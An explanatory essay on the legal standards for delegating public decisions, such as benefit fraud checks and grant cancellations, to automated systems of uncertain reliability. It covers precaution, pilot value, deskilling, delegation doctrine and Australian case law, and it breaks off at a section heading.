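# Legal standards for delegating public decisions to automated systems whose reliability is uncertain

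## What it means to hand a public decision to a machine

Public authorities use software to pay benefits, choose taxpayers for audit, screen reports of child abuse and flag claims that look fraudulent. An authority delegates a decision to an automated system when it lets the system's output decide the matter directly or, in practice, determine what an official decides. The legal limits on this delegation come mostly from older, general law, including administrative law (which governs how public bodies use their powers), the law of evidence and constitutional guarantees of fair procedure. Some countries have also passed statutes specifically on automation. The hard cases arise when an authority adopts a system before anyone knows how often it errs.

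*The Automated State* (Engstrom, 2024) traces the practice to the 1890 US census, which the Census Bureau tallied with an electromechanical punch-card machine. By 1963 the Internal Revenue Service was flying taxpayers' data on magnetic tape to a computer centre in West Virginia, which produced lists of people who owed back taxes or whose returns looked suspicious. A machine in Philadelphia could then write the notices.

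The definition above depends on what the output settles, however simple or advanced the software is. When New York City set up a task force to propose rules for automated decision systems, its members spent weeks on whether Excel counted as one. A definition limited to advanced machine learning would miss many of the notorious failures in benefits administration, which, as Engstrom points out, came from hard-coded if-then rules that someone could have followed on paper. But a definition that includes every spreadsheet would cover nearly everything a modern government does. Under the definition above, a spreadsheet that sets a disabled person's hours of home care counts, while one that totals a department's travel budget does not, because it decides nothing about anyone.

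### Who decides

In a fully automated decision, no person takes a meaningful part. Finland has put a version of this into its Administrative Procedure Act. Under the Act, as the KEHA Centre's *Automated decision-making* (2024) explains, a decision is automated if no natural person reviewed and approved it. (The KEHA Centre is a state agency that supports the Finnish employment services, and the document is its formal decision to start automating.)

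Kela, the Finnish benefits agency, routinely makes such decisions. It automatically awards child benefit and the maternity grant, and ends a benefit when a register shows that the recipient has died. Someone who applies for social assistance without sending bank statements can also get a denial that no official has read, provided nothing else in the case prevents automatic processing. Kela limits automatic decisions to issues it regards as "completely indisputable". Each decision includes a notice that it was automatic and instructions for appealing.

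In the other arrangement, decision support, the software recommends, scores or drafts, and an official formally decides. At the Finnish Patent and Registration Office (PRH), for example, the system can prepare a draft decision, which the officer in charge verifies and finalises before deciding. How much this protects people depends on whether the officer checks the draft against the file. An officer who approves drafts too quickly to check them has let the software decide, even if the officer is formally the decision-maker.

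One automated system can also act on the output of another. The KEHA Centre automatically issues statements about a person's job search, and the payers of unemployment benefit base decisions on such statements. Kela, one of those payers, lists the cancellation of unemployment benefits "on the basis of a labour policy statement" among its automatic decisions. So a person could apparently lose a benefit without an official looking at the case at either stage.

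### Fixed rules, statistical models and language models

Software also differs in where its answers come from, and that affects what a lawyer can check.

In both Finnish benefit systems, a person writes fixed rules in advance that specify which facts lead to which result, and the program applies them. The KEHA Centre automates cases where the answer follows plainly from the statute and the facts, and cases where the statute leaves room for interpretation but the authority has long decided that type of case the same way. When a case needs individual judgment, an official has to provide it. Anyone willing to take the time can check such rules against the statute.

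Developers build a statistical model by giving a program past cases with known outcomes instead of writing the rule themselves. The program finds patterns that went with each outcome and uses them to produce a score or probability for a new case. In 2016, Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, became one of the first US jurisdictions to use such a tool in child protection. The tool provides decision support by helping staff decide whether to "screen in" a household after a report of abuse, which means sending a social worker to investigate. Someone can check how often the model's scores turn out right, and for which families, but would learn little by comparing the model with the child-protection statute.

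A language model generates text in reply to a written prompt. Its developers trained it on a large amount of text, usually with no particular public decision in mind. The fullest public account of a government using one to sort people's entitlements is a US district court ruling, *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment* (McMahon, 2026). In early April 2025 the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), a federal agency that funds scholarship, cancelled more than 1,400 grants worth over $100 million. Two staff members of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a body in the president's executive office, ran the process. NEH's own staff had already rated the grants for any connection with diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI). One of the two DOGE staff members, Justin Fox, then took grants that the agency had rated "not applicable" and gave ChatGPT a short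 description of each with the same question: "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" The prompt asked for a yes or no and an explanation of under 120 characters.

Fox did not define DEI in the prompt and did not know how ChatGPT would interpret the term. ChatGPT answered "Yes" for a history of how the plastics industry lobbied American cities over their building codes, and for a project to recover ancient Jewish writings from damaged manuscripts. Fox merged the answers with the agency's ratings and gave the lists to the acting chairman, Michael McDonald. Nobody told McDonald that ChatGPT had produced the reasons. He asked the two to spare grants whose stated reason showed no link to DEI. They refused, and the cancellation letters went out under McDonald's typed name.

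It is hard to say how far ChatGPT's answers determined the outcome. The two men also used keyword searches and their own judgment, and they spared only about 40 grants from the previous administration, so they may have used many of the answers to justify choices they had already made. McMahon ruled on 7 May (ABC News, *Judge says DOGE grant terminations are unlawful and 'troubling'*, 2026) that the cancellations violated the First Amendment and equal protection, and that DOGE had no statutory authority to make them. None of these grounds depends on the use of a language model, so officials who had sorted the grants by hand on the same criteria would presumably have lost too.

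A language model prompted in this way gives a lawyer less to examine than either of the other kinds of software. It has no written rule to compare with the statute, and there is no record of its accuracy unless someone checks its answers against cases with known answers.

### Why a machine's error is a different legal problem

Officials also make mistakes, but their mistakes vary from one official to another. Engstrom notes that in US Social Security disability cases, some adjudicators grant 10% of claims and others 90%. A claimant who meets a harsh adjudicator can appeal, and the appeal addresses what went wrong. A software fault repeats in every case that meets its conditions, much as if the agency had issued an unlawful regulation without publishing it. A claimant who wins an appeal gets her own money back, but the code keeps making the same error for everyone else, including people who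 never appealed because their letter looked official and final. Engstrom judges that individual challenges to benefit decisions do little to fix systemic problems.

The cause of the error may also be hidden. When Arkansas replaced nurses' home visits with an algorithm that set disabled people's hours of care, the dispute ended up in federal court, where agency officials admitted that they did not know how the system worked. *The Automated Administrative State* (Calo and Citron, 2021) reports that the algorithm's creators and the software vendors could not or would not explain it either. A claimant cannot rebut the reason for a decision if nobody can state it. Sometimes the cause is hidden for reasons unrelated to technology. In the humanities case, the government first gave the court 27 documents as its record of the decision, none of which mentioned ChatGPT. Its use came out only after McMahon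 ordered more disclosure and the government produced about 3,700 further documents.

A court can call an official to testify about why she refused a claim. If a vendor built the system, the contract may let the vendor keep the code, design documents and test results, which it may treat as trade secrets. The agency then owes the citizen an explanation that depends on information the vendor controls.

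These problems are common but not inevitable. Engstrom argues that automation can make government more transparent than it was when it ran on paper. The argument has some merit, because an auditor can rerun a thousand old cases through a program, which nobody can do with an official's hunch. For at least five years after a case closes, the KEHA Centre must be able to show which rules determined the outcome and at which stages an official took part. An agency gets such records by designing the system to keep them and requiring them in the contract.

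### The fraud check

In a hypothetical example, a benefits agency receives 100,000 claims a year, of which 2% are fraudulent. It buys a system that flags 95% of the fraudulent claims and 5% of the honest ones. The vendor calls the system 95% accurate, which is true for both fraudulent and honest claims.

| | Flag | No flag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent claims | 1,900 | 100 | 2,000 |
| Honest claims | 4,900 | 93,100 | 98,000 |
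| All claims | 6,800 | 93,200 | 100,000 |

The system produces 6,800 flags. Of these, 4,900 are false flags, meaning that the system has marked an honest or eligible person as dishonest or ineligible. So 72% of the flags fall on honest people. If *p* is the share of claims that are fraudulent, *s* the share of fraudulent claims that the system flags and *f* the share of honest claims that it flags, the honest share of all flags is

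$$\frac{(1-p)f}{(1-p)f+ps}=\frac{0.98\times 0.05}{0.98\times 0.05+0.02\times 0.95}\approx 0.72$$

Nothing has malfunctioned. Honest claims outnumber fraudulent ones by 49 to 1, so a small error rate among the honest yields more flags than a high success rate among the fraudulent. The underlying share of fraud is called the base rate, and people who hear "95% accurate" tend to forget about it. (A system that never flagged anyone would be right about 98% of all claims.)

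The formula also shows that reducing false flags would help more than catching more fraudsters. Catching every fraudster would only lower the share of flags that fall on honest people from 72% to 71%. To lower that share to half, the agency would have to cut the false-flag rate from 5% to about 1.9%. For nine flags in ten to be correct, the rate would have to be about 0.2%.

Still, the flags are useful for deciding which claims to investigate first, because 28% of flagged claims are fraudulent, compared with 2% of all claims. But a 28% chance of fraud is a poor reason to stop someone's payments.

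### When the agency does not know its numbers

The example is unrealistic in assuming that the agency knows its error rates. With known rates, it faces risk, meaning it can work out the probabilities of the possible outcomes. More often it faces uncertainty, meaning it does not know those probabilities. Suppose it has only the vendor's assurance and a small trial, and the false-flag rate could be anywhere from 2% to 10%. Then the system will flag between 1,960 and 9,800 honest claims each year, between 51% and 84% of flagged claims will be honest, and nobody can say which end of these ranges is more likely.

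A failure mode is a particular way a system goes wrong. An employer might report wages under the wrong month, so that the fraud check works from bad data. The program might apply a wrong rule, such as counting a lump sum of back pay as one month's income when the statute spreads it over a year, and cleaner data would not fix that. Conditions might also change. If many more people take casual work with irregular pay, honest claims will start to resemble past fraudulent ones.

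Drift is a change in a system's error rate after approval because the system, the data or the population has changed. If the false-flag rate rises from 5% to 8%, the fraud check produces 7,840 false flags a year instead of 4,900, while the test report in the agency's files still shows 5%. The same people may well be wrongly flagged year after year, because the feature that causes the error, such as irregular pay, stays with them.

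The side with the burden of proof must establish its point or lose, so the same software can lead to different outcomes depending on who has the burden. If the agency has to prove fraud, a flag alone is not enough, because a flagged claimant is still more likely to be honest than fraudulent. If claimants have to prove their honesty, any honest person who has lost a payslip may be unable to do so.

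In judicial review, a court checks whether a public body acted lawfully, not whether it made the best choice. A judge reviewing the fraud check would ask whether the agency had the power to use the system, whether it followed the required procedure, and whether the reasons it gives are the ones it acted on. The judge would not decide whether catching 1,900 frauds justifies 4,900 false flags.

An agency considering the fraud check therefore has to settle several questions in order. It first decides how much caution the uncertainty justifies, because that determines how demanding it should be about everything else. It then checks whether it has the legal power to use the system, which no level of accuracy can replace. Next, it works out what class of decision this is, because a flag that prompts a letter is a different matter from one that stops the rent money. The class determines how much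 proof of reliability the agency needs before use, what rights claimants have to notice and challenge, and what part an official must play in each case. The agency can then plan the roll-out, including how small to start and what to monitor. Court review comes last, but the agency has to keep records for it from the first day.

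## Deciding how much caution the uncertainty justifies

An agency that does not know whether its fraud check will wrongly flag 2% or 10% of honest claimants can install the system anyway, refuse it, or try it out first. The argument for holding back has five premises:

1. The system could do serious harm.
2. Nobody knows how likely that harm is.
3. Some of the harm, or the delegation itself, would be hard to undo.
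4. Waiting or starting small would teach the agency something it could act on.
5. The present way of deciding is tolerable in the meantime.

The 4,900 false flags a year could cause thousands of missed rent payments if a flag stops benefits, but if it only prompts a letter, most people would lose just an afternoon. The premise that the agency doesn't know how reliable its system is can also be false. Fixed rules like those behind Finland's automatic child benefit leave an agency little to be uncertain about, even in a new program. An agency considering a statistical model can often reduce its uncertainty with little effort by running the model on old claims whose outcomes it knows.

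The premises about undoing, learning and the present practice take more work, and most of the dispute over precaution concerns them.

### Weak and strong precaution

The precautionary principle is the rule that serious possible harm can justify protective action before anyone has proved the harm. *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein, 2003) traces it to German environmental policy of the mid-1970s. The European Union's treaty later based environmental policy on it. The United States had not adopted it as a general rule when Sunstein wrote, but the Clean Air Act requires standards with an "adequate margin of safety". A federal appeals court read that requirement as an instruction to err on the side of caution.

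Under the weak form of the precautionary principle, as stated in the 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment, a government that faces a threat of serious or irreversible damage may not cite "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to postpone cost-effective protection. Applied to the fraud check, the principle would let a legislator require an official to review every flag before payments stop, even though nobody has yet shown that the system errs often. It would not settle whether the review is worth its cost. Clarke argues in *New Technologies, Common Sense and the Paradoxical Precautionary Principle* that weak versions hardly differ from cost-benefit analysis. That seems right, since an analyst who weighs harms by their probability doesn't need certainty.

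The strong form of the precautionary principle, as in the Wingspread Declaration of 1998, moves the burden of proof to whoever proposes the risky activity. Suppose the law tolerates a false-flag rate of up to 5%, and the evidence leaves the true rate anywhere between 2% and 10%. If claimants must prove that the rate is too high, they lose, and the agency may use the system. Under the strong form, the agency must prove that the rate is low enough, so it loses and has to keep testing.

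Moving the burden of proof also changes who looks for evidence. In *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics*, Sachs defends the strong form partly because it makes firms research the dangers of their products before harm occurs. This argument is even stronger for a benefits agency, which holds the old case files and can require testing in the vendor's contract, while a claimant sees only one letter.

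A lot then depends on what the agency has to prove. Requiring proof that a system will never harm an eligible person would in effect ban automation, because no agency could provide it. Human officials could not meet that test either. An agency can, however, show that its system has a false-flag rate below 5% on the agency's own past claims.

### What a pilot year is worth

Option value is what an agency gains by waiting or starting small, so that it can still change its choice when it learns more. Economists first developed the idea for decisions about land use. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, analysed irreversible choices. Henry's example was a ring road around Paris that would run through public forests.

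Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, gives the model in its simplest form. A government can develop or preserve a tract of land in each of two periods. Development is permanent. At the start of the second period the government learns what each use is worth. If *D* and *P* are the second-period values of development and preservation, and *E* means the average over the possible outcomes, the option value is

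$$E[\max(D,P)]-\max(E[D],\,E[P])$$

A government that learns the values of both uses before choosing can expect *E*[max(*D*, *P*)], while one that chooses now, based on the averages, can expect only max(*E*[*D*], *E*[*P*]). The difference is never negative, because a government that learns first can still make the choice it would have made without learning. This holds even if the government is not risk-averse. Fisher admits that generations of cost-benefit analysts, himself included, used the averages. Henry showed that this practice leads to too many irreversible decisions.

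Suppose the agency is deciding whether to automate the fraud check for two years. Compared with present practice, the system would gain the agency 10 million a year if it works, but lose it 30 million a year through wrongly stopped payments, repayments and lawsuits if it fails. A one-year pilot would cost 1 million, earn nothing and show whether the system works. If it does, the agency would delegate the check to it for the second year; otherwise, the agency would drop it.

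If the system works, piloting first leaves the agency 11 worse off, which is the cost of the pilot plus the gain missed in the first year. If the system fails and the agency could not have withdrawn it, piloting saves 59, because the agency loses 1 instead of 60. If *q* is the chance of failure, piloting is better on average only when 59*q* exceeds 11(1 − *q*), or *q* is above 11/70 (15.7%). If the agency could have switched the system off after a bad first year, piloting saves only 29, so *q* must be above 11/40 (27.5%) for piloting to be better.

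| Chance of failure | Delegate at once, no way back | Delegate at once, can stop after a year | Pilot first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12 | 15 | 8 |
| 20% | 4 | 10 | 7 |
| 30% | −4 | 5 | 6 |
| 50% | −20 | −5 | 4 |

If the chance of failure is 20%, permanent delegation is worth 4, doing nothing is worth zero, and a pilot is worth 7. An agency that compared only the first two would delegate permanently, even though a pilot would be better.

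The cut-off for piloting depends heavily on how long the agency is committed to the system. If the agency cannot withdraw a failing system for ten years instead of two, the loss is 300 and the cut-off drops from 15.7% to about 3.5%. If it can stop after a year, the cut-off stays at 27.5% no matter how long the system might have run. The agency should therefore spend at least as much effort on keeping the ability to withdraw the system as on estimating the chance of failure.

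The example overstates the value of pilots because it assumes the pilot is always right. If the pilot missed one failure in five, the cut-offs would rise to about 17% and 32%. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter on cost-benefit analysis, adds that delay gains nothing if no new information will arrive, and that it can do harm, as when governments put off dealing with global warming. The chapter also describes a study of Costa Rican forests in which option value mattered considerably less than getting the ordinary costs and benefits right. An agency that doesn't know how much a wrongly stopped payment harms a family should probably find that out first.

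A one-year pilot cannot reveal harm that takes five years to develop. Four such delayed effects could make a delegation irreversible even if it looks reversible on paper.

### Staff who lose the skill

If officials stop assessing claims themselves, they may get worse at it, and then the agency cannot easily return to human assessment or notice when the system goes wrong. The best-known evidence comes from medicine. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that began using AI to spot polyps at the end of 2021. From then on, the appointment date determined whether the doctor used the AI. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after.

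Before, the doctors found at least one adenoma (a growth that can turn into cancer) in 28.4% of 795 patients. Afterwards, they found one in 22.4% of 648, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). For comparison, Budzyń and colleagues cite a pooled analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised detection by 8.1 points while it was in use.

The AI may not have caused the drop. The researchers did not randomise the comparison between the two periods, so something else may have changed. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, told the Science Media Centre (2025) that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been busier. The average number of advanced adenomas found per patient also hardly changed.

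A newer study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no loss of skill among 13 Norwegian doctors after they stopped using AI. It covered 5,013 colonoscopies performed before the doctors had AI, while they used it and after the researchers took it away. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of patients before, 26.7% during and 27.2% after. The seven less experienced doctors improved from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, then fell to 36.3% without it. After adjustment for differences between patients, that final rate was not significantly different from their starting rate. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reported that trainees who had learned with AI performed better in later work,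 but it assessed only six doctors.

The Norwegian figures suggest that a loss as large as the Polish one is unlikely for experienced doctors, but a smaller loss is possible, and the two teams counted different things. Neither team studied people who had stopped doing the work. The Polish doctors still did colonoscopies without AI on some days, and the Norwegian doctors still handled the instrument and looked at the screen. If an agency automates every routine claim, its officials get no practice assessing them, and within a few years it may employ nobody who has ever assessed one by hand.

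### Vendors and later data

Dependence on a vendor makes it more expensive to stop using a system. The Arkansas agency that could not explain its own home-care algorithm was in a poor position to repair it or to tell another supplier what to build. In the example, suppose that switching off the fraud check after a bad first year costs 10, because the agency has to pay for a replacement and rehire staff. The cut-off for piloting then falls from 27.5% to 22%. If switching it off costs 30, the agency gains nothing by doing so for the second year, and the cut-off is the same as for a delegation that it cannot undo. A contract that gives the agency the code, the test results and its own data lowers this cost, and the agency has the most bargaining power to get those terms before it signs.

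Decisions can also distort the data that developers use to train the next version. Suppose the agency investigates only flagged claims, and one in ten of the 4,900 wrongly flagged people cannot find the papers to clear themselves. The agency never finds the 100 frauds a year that the system misses, and its files record those claims as honest. The files also show 2,390 frauds, of which 490, about a fifth, were honest claims. A new model trained on these files will learn to treat irregular pay and missing payslips as signs of fraud, and it will look accurate when the agency tests it against the same files.

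Danielle Ensign and colleagues (2018), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, proved that something like this can happen with software that sends police to districts where they have recorded crime. If only the crimes those patrols discover go back into the data, the software keeps sending patrols to the same districts regardless of the true crime rates. The researchers also showed that correcting the inputs can stop the loop. For the fraud check, the obvious correction is to investigate some unflagged claims at random, but this would take many investigations because checking 1,000 claims would turn up about one fraud.

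### Power that is hard to take back

In November 2026, the leaders of AI companies argued in public about a much larger delegation. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported that some employees of the AI developer Anthropic think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent AI (systems far more capable than people). The argument is that once AI can cure diseases or prevent disasters demonstrably better than any person, refusing to hand over control becomes irrational or even unethical, much as human driving would be hard to defend once self-driving cars were clearly safer. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has called a gradual handover a "terrible idea".

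Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called it "absurd" to suggest that he favoured surrendering human free will (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*). He said that AI should remain subject to democratic processes, and that Mills's report for Axios had blurred the difference between AI governing society and AI completing a task such as designing a drug. Axios stood by the report. Earlier that year, Amodei said that people will want to turn "life-critical" decisions over to AI. He has also said that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they make worse decisions.

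The line between governing and completing a task is hard to apply to a public agency, because a task such as a fraud check can decide whether the state stops paying someone, which is part of governing. The argument from results also depends on somebody continuing to measure the results and being able to take the decision back if they get worse. If nobody can take it back, the delegation is permanent, and the cut-off that fell to 3.5% over ten years keeps falling. A pilot also helps less here, because it shows how a system behaves while people can overrule it, which may reveal little about what would happen once they could not.

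### Risks on every side

Sunstein rejects the strong precautionary principle because "it leads in no direction at all". Every option carries some risk, including doing nothing. An agency that refuses an automated fraud check keeps paying the fraudulent claims its officials miss, and if officials check claims slowly by hand, honest people wait longer for their money. A rule against any step that might do serious harm would forbid both installing the system and leaving things as they are.

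Sunstein thinks the precautionary principle seems to give guidance only because people look at some of the risks and ignore the rest. They mind losses more than they value equal gains, and they worry about dangers that come easily to mind. They also tend to believe that nature is benign and that harm comes from human intervention. The counterpart in public administration would be a belief that officials are benign and that harm comes from machines. The news covers a scandal over an algorithm, but rarely the same number of mistakes scattered across the files of two hundred officials.

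Sachs replies that shifting the burden of proof neither demands zero risk nor ignores trade-offs. This answers part of the objection, because a burden of proof does give a direction by settling what happens when the evidence is inconclusive. But someone still has to justify choosing the present practice as the fallback, which means assessing how good it is. Sunstein accepts a narrower kind of precaution. In *Irreparability as Irreversibility* (2018), he writes that where the possible loss is irreversible, one might pay a premium to keep things as they are while new information comes in. The 11 that the agency gives up by piloting a system that turns out to work is such a premium.

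### Comparing machines with officials

Cary Coglianese and Alicia Lai (2022) argue in *Algorithm vs. Algorithm* that critics should compare automated systems with the people who would otherwise decide. People get tired, hold prejudices and decide similar cases differently. Some US disability adjudicators, for example, are much harsher than others. A legislator who compares software with a perfect official will therefore reject software that would have improved decisions.

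Suppose the agency's officials, screening by hand, catch 60% of fraudulent claims and wrongly flag 8% of honest ones, which comes to 1,200 frauds found and 7,840 honest people flagged each year. The software finds 1,900 frauds and wrongly flags 4,900 people. If the agency rejected the software because of those 4,900 errors, it would wrongly flag 2,940 more people a year than if it used it.

The option-value figures already include such a comparison, because they measure gains and losses against present practice. If the officials are worse than the agency thought by 10 a year, a working system gains 20 a year and a failed one loses only 20. The cut-off for piloting a permanent delegation then rises from 15.7% to 35%. An agency that has never measured its officials' errors therefore does not know how cautious to be about the machine. It can measure them by having a second team re-decide a sample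 of old claims without seeing the first decision.

*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg et al., 2018), the study that did most to make this case, used records of arrests in New York City from 2008 to 2013 to train a model to predict which defendants would fail to return to court if a bail judge released them. The records could not show what jailed defendants would have done if released. To get around this problem partly, the researchers started with defendants released by lenient judges, used the model to choose the riskiest of them for jail, and compared the results with those of stricter judges. In their simulation, following the model would have cut failures to appear by about a quarter with no more people in jail, or cut the number in jail by about 42% with no more failures to appear.

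The model is old technology now, and the results came from a simulation in which its ranking replaced the judges' decisions. In real courts, judges see a score and then decide for themselves. Kentucky made risk scores a mandatory part of bail decisions in 2011. Megan Stevenson's *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018) found that judges there released only slightly more people and gradually returned to their old habits, while missed court dates and crime by people awaiting trial rose somewhat. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, by Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac, found that risk scores in Virginia changed who received long sentences but did not clearly reduce reoffending, partly because judges were lenient with young defendants, whom the tool rated as high risk.

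These findings do not refute Kleinberg and colleagues. Kentucky and Virginia used simple points scores, which were cruder than the New York model, and the judges' departures from the scores may have been the problem. Victoria Angelova and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, found that 90% of the judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, while the other 10% did better. A judge who spares a 19-year-old may also be pursuing a legitimate aim that a prediction of reoffending leaves out. So Coglianese and Lai are right to insist on a comparison with real officials, but the agency has to compare those officials with the software as its staff will use it, not with a simulation of the software on its own.

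### When to wait and when to go ahead

The case for caution is stronger when the agency could not easily reverse the delegation, a trial would expose the likely failures, and the present practice is tolerable. The case against it is stronger when the agency can in practice switch the system off within a year and keeps the staff to take over, when the officials' own record is so bad that every month of delay hurts people, or when nobody would learn anything by waiting. Postponing a system for a year without testing it, for example, delays any benefits without reducing the uncertainty.

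The agency usually will not know the chance of failure, but it only needs to know whether that chance is above or below the cut-off. If even that is unclear, it can compare how much worse, on average, each choice could turn out than the other. Suppose the chance of failure could be anything from 5% to 40%. If the delegation is permanent, piloting does at most 7.5 worse than delegating at once, while delegating at once does up to 17 worse than piloting. If the agency can stop after a year, piloting does up to 9 worse and delegating at once at most 5 worse. An agency that wants to limit its largest possible shortfall would pilot if the delegation is permanent and delegate at once if it can stop after a year.

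This arithmetic adds up gains and losses regardless of who bears them. A woman who loses her flat because the system wrongly flagged her gains nothing from the fraud the agency stopped elsewhere. Sunstein's weighing of risks and the option-value calculation both allow her loss to be traded for that benefit unless the analyst gives her loss a very high weight. Benefit statutes often rule out this trade because they entitle each eligible person to the payment, however much the system saves overall.

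## Finding legal authority for the delegation

A public body has only the powers that the law gives it, so the agency needs a legal basis to use the fraud check to stop payments. It first looks for a statute that gives an official the power to stop a payment. It then asks whether that official may delegate the power, whether a machine may receive it, and whether using it requires discretion, meaning a choice that someone has to make case by case.

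### The power and the official who holds it

Most powers come with a condition. Suppose the benefits statute lets the agency's director stop a payment once she is satisfied that the claimant is not entitled to it. Only 28% of flagged claimants are fraudulent, so a flag alone could not reasonably satisfy her. If another section lets her ask any claimant for payslips, she may be able to use the same flags to choose whom to ask. The agency therefore needs legal authority for each way it uses a flag.

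The director cannot decide 100,000 claims herself. Under a common-law maxim, someone with a delegated power may not delegate it further, but courts have never required ministers to read every file. In *Carltona v Commissioners of Works* (1943), England's Court of Appeal accepted that officials may use a minister's powers in the minister's name, because the minister answers to Parliament for what they do. Many statutes also list the people an official may delegate to.

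Neither the *Carltona* principle nor a delegation clause easily covers a machine, because *Carltona* depends on a chain of command between people and delegation clauses normally refer to an officer or a person. An agency can reply that the program is only a tool, like a calculator, and that an official still decides. That argument is convincing for a program that adds up a claimant's income, but much less so for one that produces a score nobody checks.

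### American limits on passing power along

In the United States, Congress may give power to an agency only if the statute contains an "intelligible principle" to guide the agency. The Supreme Court set this test in a 1928 tariff case. The test is easy to pass, and 1935 is the only year in which the Court struck down statutes for failing it. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Court upheld a telecommunications subsidy fund even though Congress had set no dollar limit on how much the agency could raise. The major questions doctrine is stricter. An agency that claims a power of vast economic or political significance must point to clear authorisation from Congress, as the Court held in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022). One agency's fraud check is unlikely to be that significant, though a plan to run every federal benefit through one system might be.

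Other rules limit what the agency itself may pass on. In *US Telecom Association v. FCC* (2004), a federal appeals court presumed that an agency may delegate to its own subordinates unless Congress has indicated otherwise. For outsiders it presumed the opposite, because they may have different goals from the agency, and the public can no longer tell whom to hold responsible. Outsiders may still gather facts and give advice. The subsidy fund survived in 2025 partly because the private company that prepared its figures only advised, while the agency kept the decision. (The humanities grant cancellations, by contrast, failed partly because DOGE had no statutory power to make them.)

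The legal position is more doubtful when a vendor chooses the score at which the fraud check flags a claim, because that score determines how many honest people the system flags. If the agency's staff accept the vendor's default without examining it, a private company has in effect made a public decision. The agency can easily avoid this by setting the score itself and recording its reasons.

Cary Coglianese and David Lehr argued in *Regulating by Robot* (2017) that machine learning fits the intelligible-principle test well, because developers must state a goal in precise mathematical terms before a model can optimize for it. The argument applies better to the statistical models of that time than to a language model given a one-line prompt containing an undefined term.

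Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, proposes using the same body of law to decide when people should let AI systems make decisions about AI governance. Legislatures and courts already supervise agencies that know more than they do and may have different aims, and Caputo thinks people who use advanced AI are in much the same position. They would give the AI a specific, limited task with clear guidance, by analogy with the intelligible principle requirement. They would also reserve some matters, such as critical risk thresholds or the military use of autonomous AI, for people or for AI under close human instruction, by analogy with the major questions doctrine. Caputo would also require the AI to give reasons, follow a set procedure and take account of public comments.

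In one of Caputo's examples, an AI proposes how capable a new model must be before its developer has to run a full safety evaluation, and an accountable person accepts or rejects that threshold. This resembles the American rule that outsiders may advise while the agency decides. But Caputo presents the proposal as preliminary, and it leaves out part of what makes the rules work for agencies. A court can demand an agency's records and overturn its decision, and a president or legislature can replace its leaders or cut its budget. An AI system has no comparable stake in obeying, so the pressure has to be applied to whoever deployed it. The analogy also doesn't create legal authority, so a benefits agency that gives its software excellent guidance still needs a statute that lets the software decide.

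### Whether a computer's output is a decision

Australian statutes often provide this authority through a deeming clause. Under section 6A of the Social Security (Administration) Act 1999, the head of the department may arrange for computer programs to make any decision she could make, and the law deems the program's decision to be hers. Britain's Social Security Act 1998 similarly allows a computer to make benefit decisions if an officer is responsible for its operation. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Instructor Guidance Note* (2026), written for Australian officials who commission bills, advises that a system needs express statutory authority before it can make decisions under legislation. The bill must also nominate someone, by position or title, who has ultimate responsibility for each decision. A claimant then has someone to challenge, although that person has probably never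 seen the claim.

Without such a clause, an automated output may not count as a decision. The main authority is the Federal Court of Australia's *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018). In November 2014 Joseph Pintarich owed the tax office about A$1.16 million, including about A$335,000 in interest, and his accountant asked the office to waive the interest. An officer keyed some details into a template for bulk letters, and the computer generated a letter that went out without the officer reading it. In the letter, the office agreed to accept a "payout figure" of A$839,115, interest included, by 30 January 2015, about A$318,000 less than the full debt. Pintarich showed the letter to his bank, borrowed the money and paid on time. The tax office later maintained that nobody had decided to waive the interest, and in 2016 it waived only a very small part.

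All three judges thought Pintarich had read the letter correctly, but two, Moshinsky and Derrington, ruled against him. They held that a decision to waive interest requires both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward act expressing it. The officer had reached no conclusion about the interest, so there was no decision. The two judges accepted that the result might seem unfair, but thought similar cases were unlikely to arise often.

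Kerr, dissenting, would have asked whether the officer's conduct was within the agency's normal practices and whether the world at large would understand it as a decision. Otherwise, an agency could disown a letter it had sent by arguing that the letter differed from what its officer had in mind. Kerr also doubted that such cases would stay rare, because several departments already relied on automated systems for bulk decisions. He wrote that the legal idea of a decision "cannot be static". The High Court refused to hear a further appeal, as Campbell reported in *Automated ATO ‘decision’ letter generates uncertainty after High Court bid fails* (2018).

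Kerr's view is more convincing, at least for automated systems. No mental process precedes a fully automated refusal of benefits, so under the majority's test a claimant might have nothing to appeal, and the agency could withdraw an automated award at any time. The majority did leave room for exceptions by calling its test a general statement that may not fit every issue. A deeming clause is safer, but it has to cover the program that was actually used. A clause for decisions about interest would probably not have helped Pintarich, because the tax office used the template to print letters and never arranged for it to decide anything.

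### Powers that call for judgment

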